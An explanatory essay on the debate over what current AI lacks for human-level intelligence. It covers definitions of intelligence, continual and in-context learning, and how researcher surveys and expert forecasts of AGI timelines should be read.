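# What researchers say is still missing for human-level AI: theories and evidence on intelligence, learning and wisdom

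## What the debate is about and how the models in it learn

Human-level AI means a machine that matches people across the range of cognitive tasks, from arithmetic and conversation to planning a project or picking up a new trade. Surveys and company statements more often call it artificial general intelligence (AGI). That term has no agreed definition, and Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, notes that its meaning has slipped since the days when only technical papers used it. The systems at the centre of the debate are large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They improve quickly. Many researchers nonetheless think that some of the obstacles to human-level AI are conceptual, and most respondents to a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence doubted that scaling up current approaches would be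 enough. The argument turns on four questions:

1. What is intelligence, and how does it arise?
2. Can machines learn as people do?
3. Can machines be wise?
4. Can scaling alone close the gaps that remain?

Engineers have made a lot of progress in AI without settling what intelligence is. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", used the working definition "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". But in *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) also conceded that there was not yet a solid definition that didn't rely on a comparison to humans, because nobody could say in general which kinds of computation count as intelligent.

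Driving illustrates the question about learning. A teenager in Florida can take the driving test after 50 supervised hours at the wheel. Waymo's robotaxi software has driven more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a July 2026 article in Transformer. The teenager has also spent sixteen years watching things move, but the difference in experience is still enormous. Wisdom is harder to define, but it roughly means good judgement when the facts are incomplete and people's aims conflict, and it includes a sense of what one does not know.

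Scaling means improving a model by using more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), data and computing power while keeping the method largely the same. An article in Transformer found little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working. It also quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who says that scaling language models will not by itself lead to human-level AI. Both can be true, because a method can keep producing better systems without ever producing a particular ability.

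### New ideas or more computing

The disagreement is older than language models. In lecture slides, McCarthy (2004) asked whether "more of the same", meaning computers a thousand times faster, more hand-written axioms and bigger neural nets, would lead to human-level AI. He answered "No" and added that "most likely we need fundamental new ideas". He estimated that human-level AI was anywhere from five to 500 years away. He thought the computers of the 1970s were fast enough, had anyone known how to program them. In *From Here to Human-Level AI*, he traced the problem to programs working only where a person had decided beforehand which facts mattered. His example was an exam question that asks how to find a building's height with a barometer. The examiner wants a calculation from air pressure, but a student could also drop the barometer from the roof and time its fall, compare its shadow with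 the building's, or offer it to the janitor in exchange for the height. No programmer can list in advance all the knowledge needed to grade such answers. McCarthy expected every approach to meet this problem, including neural networks. His slides added that a human-level agent must not depend on a person to revise its concepts when experience changes.

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019), a founder of reinforcement learning (learning from rewards that follow the learner's own actions), drew a different lesson from the field's history. He argued that researchers keep building their own understanding of a subject into their programs, which helps for a while and then stalls, and that general methods that can use more computing, namely search and learning, overtake it. Massive search beat the world chess champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people play.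 In speech recognition, statistical methods outperformed programs built around words, phonemes and the vocal tract. The contrast with McCarthy is sharpest in Go. In 2007 he called the weakness of Go programs scandalous and blamed it on the lack of a mechanism people use, which is to divide the board into smaller positions, analyse each, and then consider how they interact. By Sutton's account, success came about 20 years after chess, from search combined with learning by self-play, and efforts to build in human knowledge proved irrelevant or worse. McCarthy used a different standard, so this apparent defeat does not necessarily refute him. He held that whenever a computer needs far more computation than a person for the same task, its designers have not understood the mechanism. By that standard, a machine can win at Go while its designers still do not understand the game.

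### From random weights to a working model

A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a strength called its weight. The weights start out as random numbers, and training stores what the network learns in them. In pretraining, the model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). If it gives the token that actually follows a probability *p*, its error, or loss, is −log *p*. A probability of one quarter gives a loss of about 1.39, and a probability of one half gives about 0.69. An algorithm then calculates which small change to each weight would have lowered the loss, makes the change, and moves on to more text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands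 of specialised chips.

The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers and on human ratings, then apply reinforcement learning to tasks that a program can check. For example, the model writes out intermediate steps for a mathematics problem and ends with an answer. A program compares the answer with the known solution, and training adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more probable. In general, a reinforcement learner maximises the expected value of Σ γᵗ *r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ), the sum of the rewards *r* for its actions *a* in situations *s*, where a factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. On a checkable task, the reward usually arrives only at the end.

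This second stage matters for the debate because it rewards what works, even if no human ever wrote it down. One weakness is that somebody has to supply the reward, and no automatic checker exists for much of what people do at work. The stage also complicates what "scaling" means. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from training after pretraining and from extra computing at the time of use, and less from size alone, so people who defend scaling in 2026 are defending a different method from the one critics attacked in 2020.

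The developer then deploys the model, freezing its weights and adding tools, filters and a user interface. A user's praise or corrections do not change the weights. When a chatbot seems to remember a customer, the software has stored some text in a separate database and put it back into the model's input, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains. Freezing the weights avoids two problems. A model that updated itself on every user's feedback would be easy to corrupt, and new training can wipe out old abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Developers do train their models further and release the results as new versions, so the weights stay fixed only between versions.

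Critics see a deep flaw in this arrangement. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) wrote that models learn "essentially nothing" after deployment. They argue that even before deployment, human experts do the part of learning that a child does alone: they choose the data, decide what to predict from what, and fix the order of the training stages. Sutton agrees. In his essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which some readers know only as a slogan for bigger models, he called for agents that can discover as people do, rather than ones that contain what people have already discovered. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he said that all learning is continual and that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. He has a stake in the answer because he co-founded a company to build the alternative.

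### Two ways to teach a model an office procedure

Suppose a firm changes its rules for claiming travel costs. Claims above 400 euros now go to the department head before the finance office, and foreign invoices need an extra form. The firm wants its AI assistant to follow the new rules.

The firm can paste the memo into the model's input together with each claim. The model then adapts its answers to the memo without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. This works immediately but lasts only while the memo is in the input. Alternatively, the firm can fine-tune the model by training it further on documents and worked examples of the new procedure. This changes the weights, and the model can then apply the rules without the memo.

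A model can make better use of facts in its input than of facts it was fine-tuned on, even though fine-tuning is the method that lasts. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, the same invented facts by either route. In one test the facts linked fictional celebrities to descriptions. After fine-tuning on sentences that put the name before the description, the model scored near zero when it had to pick the name that fitted a description. With all the sentences in its input, it scored close to the maximum. In the travel claims example, a model fine-tuned on "claims above 400 euros go to Ms Okafor" could similarly fail when asked which claims Ms Okafor receives. The researchers also ran a preliminary test with a made-up procedure for rewriting mathematical expressions,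 holding back some combinations of rules. In-context learning again did better, most clearly when there were few examples.

In-context learning did not always have a clear advantage, and it barely helped when the training material contained a single fact about a category and the test covered everything that followed from it. Very long inputs also caused interference. Fine-tuning's weakness was partly due to its training data. When the team had a model draw inferences from the material in context and added these to the training set, fine-tuning improved a great deal and sometimes outperformed in-context learning. Such repairs may not give the model a unified grasp of a fact, however. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) studied training methods that reduce the reversal failure and found signs that the networks store the two directions of a fact as separate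 entries.

In-context learning also works poorly when the material is as messy as real work. For *CL-bench*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts write 500 sets of documents, including product manuals and the legal system of an invented country, with 1,899 tasks that depend on them. Ten leading models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Without the documents, the success rate fell below 1%, so the tasks tested new learning. Models often failed because they ignored what the documents said. These figures date from February 2026 and do not cover the stronger models released since. Still, the problem seems hard to fix quickly. In July, *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) reported that twelve existing methods brought only limited gains over giving the model the full documents.

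### Three claims that need separate arguments

The assistant might send a foreign invoice down the domestic route on Monday, and then make the same mistake in a new conversation on Tuesday, even though a colleague had corrected it. It lacks the ability, which we will call X, to make a lasting change to its own weights after a mistake on the job. A critic might say three things in response.

1. Current systems lack X.
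2. The current method cannot produce X.
3. Human-level AI needs X.

Tuesday's mistake supports the claim that current systems lack X, but the current method might still be able to produce X. The firm could collect each day's corrections and fine-tune the model on them overnight, using the same algorithms that trained it, and its reasons for not doing so might be only cost and caution. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in August 2025 that continual learning may be "not as difficult as it seems".

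Suppose he is wrong, and nightly training always damages something else the model could do. Then the current method cannot produce X, but human-level AI might still not need X. The firm could keep the corrections in a file and add it to the model's input every morning, and the invoices would go to the right place. If such notes worked as well in every job as they do in this one, a machine could match people without learning the way they do. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects something close to this. Transformer quotes him as saying that continued scaling will yield a result indistinguishable from human learning.

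Anyone who concludes that current methods will stop short of human-level AI has to show both that human-level AI needs a certain ability and that these methods cannot produce it. Public statements often skip a step. In The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes*, Jerry Tworek, who worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, says that models have no good mechanism for updating their knowledge after failure, and that he would not call a model AGI unless it could work its way out of difficulties. He describes what current systems lack and what AGI needs, but does not show that current methods cannot produce it. Defenders of these methods skip steps too. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies that language models would transform society even without continual learning, which may well be true, but a technology can transform society without reaching human level.

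### What each kind of evidence can settle

Surveys show what researchers believe, and definitions settle what would count as missing, but neither shows what a machine can do. Theories of how intelligence arises suggest which ingredients to look for, though they need experiments to support them. A proof can permanently rule out an ability, but only for systems that meet its assumptions. Scaling laws forecast a model's prediction error, not which skills it will have. Controlled experiments are the best way to show that particular models lack something, although the results may not apply to newer models. Researchers can sometimes look inside a network and find a representation that sceptics say is absent, but failing to find it is much weaker evidence. Psychological tests were designed for people, and a machine may pass one in a way the designers never considered. Real-world use shows whether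 a gap matters in practice. This evidence is valuable because systems tend to do better in tests than in ordinary work, a difference the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evaluation gap".

The claim that human-level AI needs a particular ability is the hardest to test. Humans are the only known example of human-level intelligence, and they show that their abilities together are sufficient for it, not that each one is necessary. A single machine that reached human level without one of these abilities would prove that ability unnecessary.

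## What researchers say in surveys and interviews

In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. People quote this figure more than any other in this debate. The survey was part of a larger study, for which Francesca Rossi, then the society's president, picked 24 experienced researchers, who worked on 17 topics from summer 2024 to spring 2025. The survey asked the society's community about these topics, and 475 people responded. According to AAAI (2025), 67% of them worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students.

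AAAI's question was broader than most reports of it suggest. It covered "scaling up current AI approaches", which include reinforcement learning, search and logic-based methods as well as language models. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* narrowed the finding in its headline, and TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing* presented it as a judgment on adding computing power and data to current models. A researcher might believe, for example, that a language model will reach human level once someone connects it to an existing logic-based planner. She would say that scaling language models is not enough, but she might well say that scaling current approaches is, since both parts already exist. Read literally, the 76% is therefore a broader judgment than The Decoder's headline suggests, although some respondents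 may have had only language models in mind.

The answers also date from early 2025 at the latest. Large-scale reinforcement learning on checkable tasks was then only beginning to count as a "current approach", and it has driven much of the progress since. A respondent could now expect that method to reach AGI without contradicting her earlier answers. Respondents could also doubt scaling without doubting AGI itself. According to The Decoder, 82% in the same survey wanted public control of any AGI that private companies develop, and 70% opposed halting research until safety mechanisms are in place.

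### The panel's list of gaps and the people who answered

The 24 panellists had help with the AGI chapter from Yoshua Bengio, Peter Norvig and Besmira Nushi. In The Decoder's summary, the study found that current systems

- struggle to plan over long periods
- cannot learn continuously
- lack a structured memory of particular events (episodic memory)
- reason poorly about cause and effect
- interact poorly with the physical world.

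All of these describe what systems lacked in early 2025. They don't establish whether scaling could ever supply it or whether human-level AI needs it. The AAAI panel did discuss necessity in its chapter on embodied AI, meaning systems that sense and act through a body. It wrote that such systems can test and revise causal models by acting on the world, but conceded that a body is "not strictly necessary" for this.

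Survey respondents could skip topics, and only 31% of them, about 147 people, answered the questions about embodiment. Of these, 75% agreed that embodiment is important for the future of AI research, which is roughly 110 people, or 23% of everyone who took the survey. The views of the other 69% are unknown. People who work on a topic are more likely to answer questions about it, a bias AAAI itself warned of, and 74% of those who answered said embodiment was relevant to their own research. A person can also think embodiment is important for research without thinking that human-level AI needs a body. When AAAI asked whether embodied AI requires robots or can develop in simulated worlds, 52% called robotics useful and only 20% called it essential.

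Another of the study's headline results comes from only part of the sample. The Decoder reported that over 60% of researchers think a system approaching human-like reasoning would have to be at least half symbolic, meaning built on explicit rules and logic. The exact figure was 61.8%, but only slightly over 55% of respondents had chosen the reasoning questions, so about a third of the full sample expressed this view. It is also unclear whether "half symbolic" would be measured in lines of code, computing time or something else. If the AGI questions were optional too, the 76% covers only respondents who were interested enough in AGI to answer them.

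None of the 24 panel members listed OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, the companies with the most experience of scaling, as their employer. The study therefore mostly records how scaling looked to people outside those companies, though this does not make the panel wrong.

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes a more recent poll that asked nearly the same question. The publication Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in the first nine days of October 2026. It found that 52.4% said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% said current methods are sufficient, and 26.2% said they might be. The drop from 76% to 52% in under two years may not mean that doubt has fallen, because the Cybernews poll offered a middle answer in different words, drew on different people, and was small enough that even a perfectly random sample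 would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

The poll is more useful for showing that people can think AGI needs a breakthrough and still expect it soon. Of its respondents, 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five years, or 66% in total. Since 52.4% said AGI needs a breakthrough, at least 18% of respondents must be in both groups if everyone answered both questions. Some of them may have contradicted themselves by saying that AGI already exists and still needs a breakthrough, but any others expect the breakthrough within five years.

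### How wording moves the date

The largest survey of AI researchers comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has repeated it since 2016. It asks when people expect "high-level machine intelligence", defined as AI that can, unaided, accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For its latest round, the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses, about 10%, and analysed 1,580 of them. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the year by which respondents thought the chance would reach 50%:

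| Survey round | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 2042 |

AI Impacts published the December 2024 answers only in September 2026, so they predate most of the models now in use. The group also thinks its sample probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the venues it sampled from.

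AI Impacts also asks when all occupations will be fully automatable, meaning that for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people. Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every occupation too. This milestone therefore cannot come later than high-level machine intelligence. Yet respondents put its 50% date at 2098, 56 years after the date for high-level machine intelligence. In the 2023 round, the dates were 2116 for occupations and 2047 for high-level machine intelligence. AI Impacts asked only some participants about high-level machine intelligence, so perhaps no individual gave contradictory answers. The group does not know why the gap is so large, though the definitions and the way it asks the questions may explain part of it. Perhaps people picture a surgeon or a plumber when they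 read "occupation", and something a computer already does when they read "task".

Surveyors can also ask either for the year in which the chance of human-level AI reaches 50%, or for the chance by a given year. AI Impacts asks both, since people don't answer the two consistently.

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe* (2022), a survey of researchers in language technology, deliberately left AGI undefined because some respondents would have objected to any definition. Of those surveyed, 57% agreed that recent research had significantly advanced the field towards AGI, though they may have meant different things by the term. The AAAI result concerned whether current approaches can reach AGI, so the two findings are compatible.

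The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of experts (AI scientists, industry professionals, economists and policy researchers) and "superforecasters", people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their answers to a survey conducted between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a median of 2047.

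The 2050 figure assumes that the panel will agree this century, so it leaves out the 20% of cases in which the panel doesn't. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. It reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%, which happens somewhere between 2050 and 2065. Reporting that experts "expect AGI by 2050" therefore makes them sound several years more optimistic than they are. This calculation is rough, because medians from different questions need not combine so neatly.

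The question is also about what panellists will agree on, which is not quite the same as whether AGI will exist. The institute blurred this distinction in a 2025 white paper, where it presented answers about how fellow panellists would judge the state of AI as if they were direct probabilities. It corrected the text after readers objected.

Surveys with stricter definitions of AGI don't always give later dates. AI Impacts has the strictest standard, since "every task" includes physical work, but its 50% date of 2042 is earlier than the Forecasting Research Institute's, which covers only desk work and comes from answers given 16 months later. So who answers and how the question is put probably matter at least as much as what counts as AGI. Experts also disagree a great deal within a single survey, and a median hides both that disagreement and each expert's own uncertainty. *The Longitudinal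 Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that each accounted for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts.

### What individual researchers say is missing

Individual statements show what a researcher thinks is missing more clearly than surveys, which count opinions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, divides the field into two camps.

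One camp holds that current architectures will reach AGI with enough data and computing power, helped by tools, document retrieval and step-by-step reasoning. Its main evidence is that training at larger scale has produced abilities across many subjects, which its members take as a sign that the models are learning something general about intelligence. They expect incremental improvements to the architecture but deny that AGI needs a new paradigm. The other camp ranges from people who expect the gains from scaling to level off to those who think current systems lack something fundamental, such as a world model (an internal representation that lets a system predict how its surroundings change).

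| Researcher | Date | Position | Affiliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richard Sutton | 2019 | Researchers should build agents that can discover things for themselves (*The Bitter Lesson*) | Later co-founded a company to build an alternative to language models |
| Yann LeCun | 2022 | Current systems lack world models and causal reasoning, in the summary of *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* | Then at Meta |
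| Stuart Russell | 2025 | Investment in scaling was misplaced without a comparable effort to understand the results, as TechSpot quotes him | University of California, Berkeley; member of the AAAI panel |
| Dario Amodei | August 2025 | Continual learning may be less difficult than it seems | Head of Anthropic |
| Yann LeCun | July 2026 | Scaling language models will not by itself lead to human-level AI (quoted in Transformer) | Formerly at Meta |

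The critics disagree about what is missing. LeCun wants world models, Sutton wants agents that never stop learning, and Russell's complaint is that researchers, rather than machines, lack understanding. A large majority against scaling, as in the AAAI survey, can therefore contain several small groups with incompatible proposals. Researchers also tend to name the gap they work on. Digital Watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence*, the record of a panel discussion, describes Yejin Choi as a critic of scaling laws who works on continual learning and test-time training, in which a model keeps adjusting itself while in use. Such researchers may have chosen their subject because they had identified the real obstacle, or years of working on it may have made it look like the obstacle.

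Amodei's claim is narrower than people sometimes take it to be. He said only that one ability may prove easy, which does not mean that present methods need nothing else. Still, the view that they might be enough is not unusual. In the Cybernews poll, 45.6% of researchers answered either "sufficient" or "might be sufficient".

Both camps have money at stake. Amodei's company sells the models whose future he is predicting, and Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes a remark in The Economist that some of the grandest claims may come "with at least one eye on marketing". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that ten-person companies worth a billion dollars will appear "pretty soon". That forecast attracts attention and is hard to prove wrong because it has no date. The critics have businesses too. Sutton's company needs investors to believe that language models will fall short, and Transformer's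 July 2026 article was about researchers who are betting billions on that. Academics have a less obvious interest. AAAI notes that universities do not develop the leading models because of the scale and cost, so they can compete if future progress depends on ideas rather than computing. These interests don't prove either side wrong, but they are a reason to give more weight to statements that events can test.

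### How well the experts have predicted progress

The best evidence of how accurate experts' forecasts are comes from benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems. In November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how well the best model would score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

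GPT-5.2 reached 33% about five years ahead of the median forecast, but the jump was smaller than it looks. The test had only 15 problems, so 33% means five. Before GPT-5.2, each of the four leading models had solved one problem, though not all the same one, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 brought the total to five.

In earlier forecasts, experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on the benchmarks MATH, MMLU and QuaLITY, which test competition mathematics, knowledge of many academic subjects and the reading of long texts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% probability and domain experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). One such surprise could be chance, but several in a row in the same direction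 suggest that the forecasters were too cautious.

The spring 2026 panel already looks cautious as well. It made predictions about a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The measure is the length of software task that a model can complete 80% of the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. The best value was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours. More than four fifths of the rise expected for the year had therefore happened by early May. This is relevant to the AAAI panel's complaint about long-term planning because longer tasks generally require more of it, though software tasks are a favourable case.

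Not all forecasters have underestimated the pace of AI progress. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviews a similar exercise for 2025, in which the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue growth and too high on how much the public would care about AI. The forecasters' median date for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030. Their accuracy on benchmarks gives some reason to take that date seriously, but they were self-selected and their record covers only one year.

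This record also covers predictions of benchmark scores, not of AGI. Benchmarks are existing tests, and developers can work to improve their scores on them. AGI may depend on an ability that no benchmark measures, so a forecaster could be right about every score and still be wrong by decades about when AGI will arrive. Nobody has yet checked a prediction about AGI against an agreed result. The closest substitute for a long track record is how the predictions have changed over time, and they have changed less than the AI Impacts series suggests. Müller and Bostrom (2025), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, describe a survey from 2012 and 2013, before large language models existed, in which experts gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050. The median answers from December 2024 and spring 2026 fall in the same decade.

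## Definitions of intelligence and what each one counts as missing

A list of gaps, such as the AAAI panel's, depends on a standard for what a complete intelligence would have. Researchers often don't state that standard, but a few have defined theirs precisely enough to check. Three of these definitions matter most in this debate, and they lead to different lists of gaps. One requires no particular ability, one depends on how efficiently a system learns, and one requires ten separate abilities, including long-term memory.

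### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter compared definitions of human intelligence by psychologists and looked for what they had in common. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

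- π is the agent, meaning any rule that looks at everything the agent has observed, done and earned so far and chooses the next action.
- μ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
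- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

One of their examples is an environment that repeatedly tosses two coins and pays the agent a dollar whenever it correctly guesses the number of heads. With fair coins, the best strategy is to always guess one head. If the coins are heavily biased, a more intelligent agent will notice after some rounds and change its guess.

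Every extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Suppose one game takes 10 bits to describe and another takes 20, though real programs would be longer. Earning just a tenth of the possible reward in the simpler game then adds about a hundred times as much to an agent's score as playing the complex game perfectly. This is why Legg and Hutter ranked Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, below a very basic program that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward in which situations. The basic program earns a little reward in almost every environment, including the many where Deep Blue earns almost none because it can only play chess.

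The weights need a justification, because nobody can weight infinitely many environments equally. Legg and Hutter appealed to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. For example, people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits all four numbers and gives 58 next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for these weights.

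Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because nobody can calculate K in general. Proving that a program is the shortest requires knowing what every shorter program produces, but some of those run forever, and no general method can identify which ones. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledged in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes a practical test hard to build. Legg and Hutter had not seen it as a flaw in the definition. They compared intelligence to randomness, which mathematicians define as the absence of any pattern, even though no test can check for every pattern. If mathematicians defined randomness as passing a fixed set of tests, someone could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all.

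The choice of reference machine, the idealised computer on which the programs run, is a more serious problem. Switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two. That sounds harmless, but 20 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of a million. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved how much damage this can do. Their argument applies even to AIXI, the theoretical agent that scores highest on the original measure:

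1. Note AIXI's first action.
2. Construct an environment that pays nothing forever if an agent starts with that action, and pays the maximum if it starts with any other.
3. Choose a reference machine on which this environment has such a short description that it receives 99.9% of the total weight.

With one choice of machine, AIXI scores at most 0.1%, and every agent that starts differently scores at least 99.9%. With another, an agent that does nothing comes close to the top score. Leike and Hutter call such machines unnatural, but there is no agreed way to tell them from natural ones. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is "entirely subjective", and their view carries some weight because Hutter helped to invent the score.

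Under this definition, a system lacks something only if it earns less reward than it could. Legg and Hutter treated reasoning, planning and memory as possible causes of success, and allowed that a machine might succeed through abilities people don't have. A model with frozen weights could therefore score as well as one that updates its weights every day, provided it could use its whole history as input. The definition also doesn't specify what score counts as human level. Legg and Hutter didn't know how a person would score, and wondered whether people would score far above some learning programs, since much of the brain is specialised for human senses.

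### Skill and what it cost to acquire

Leike and Hutter also noted that an agent could score well on the measure by memorising AIXI's actions for the first stretch of every environment. Such an agent would be an enormous lookup table that had worked out nothing for itself, but it would still score well because the measure depends only on an agent's actions.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, summarises this as the ability to gain new competencies from minimal experience. Roughly, a system is more intelligent if it can handle situations less like those it has already met, and if it needs less built-in knowledge and practice to do so.

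Suppose three programs play a newly invented board game equally well. One learned it in 50 games and another in 50 million games against itself. The third never practised, because its programmers wrote in a strategy they had worked out. Someone who only watched them play could not tell them apart, but by Chollet's definition the program that needed 50 games is by far the most intelligent. The difference would show if the rules changed. Legg and Hutter observed that Kasparov would still be formidable at a modified form of chess, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until engineers had reworked it.

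High skill that results from unlimited practice is weak evidence of intelligence because almost any learner can achieve it. At the extreme, a program could try every move in every position and record what worked. Its final skill would mainly show how much practice its developers gave it. Legg and Hutter had made a similar point, writing that trying a vast number of possible solutions may eventually work without much intelligence. They wanted an intelligent agent to learn quickly during the test, but their formula has no term for what the agent learned beforehand.

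Chollet's definition is hard to apply fairly to a language model. A model that learns an invented game from three examples in its input looks extremely efficient, unless one also counts the text it was trained on. Calling that text "prior knowledge" instead of "experience" doesn't help the model, since both count against it. But people also bring years of childhood and whatever evolution built into their brains to a new game, and nobody knows how to measure this in the same units as training data. Comparisons are most convincing when a task needs little prior knowledge, which is what Chollet aimed for with the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles with coloured grids.

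On this view, current systems lack sample efficiency, the ability to learn a skill from little experience. Whether human-level AI needs it depends on how often new tasks come up. A very slow learner could match people at every existing job if it had practised each one enough, but it would fall behind when a job changed and nobody had the data or a simulator for more practice. The working definition Bakshi adopts is meant to include Chollet's emphasis on efficiency, but it requires only that a system can acquire competencies "given sufficient time and information", so the program that needed 50 million games would satisfy it.

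### Ten abilities from human testing

Legg, Hutter and Chollet all tried to define intelligence for any possible machine. Hendrycks, Song and a large group of colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, based their definition on people instead. Their paper, *A Definition of AGI* (2025), defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the breadth and depth of its cognitive abilities. They measure this using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which most major intelligence tests for people now draw on.

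The theory comes from more than a century of giving people many different mental tests and analysing which scores rise and fall together. It has three levels. A general factor, *g*, reflects the fact that people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. Below it are broad abilities such as reasoning and working memory, and below those are narrow abilities such as remembering a story. Hendrycks and colleagues derived ten domains from the broad abilities and gave each a weight of 10%. They published these scores in October 2025:

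| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates and limited flights | 0% | 7% |
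| Working memory | Put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address someone mentioned earlier in the day | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses of a pencil, without inventing facts in other answers | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two made-up words rhyme | 0% | 6% |
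| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

This profile shows where progress was fast and where there was none. Mathematics went from 4% to full marks in one generation of models, while storage stayed at zero. Retrieval stayed at 4% because both models could produce ideas fluently but scored zero for avoiding false statements. Within reasoning, GPT-5 still scored zero on adaptation, which tests whether a system can work out an unstated sorting rule from being told "right" or "wrong". The scores are for models from 2023 and 2025, so they don't show which gaps remain in models released since.

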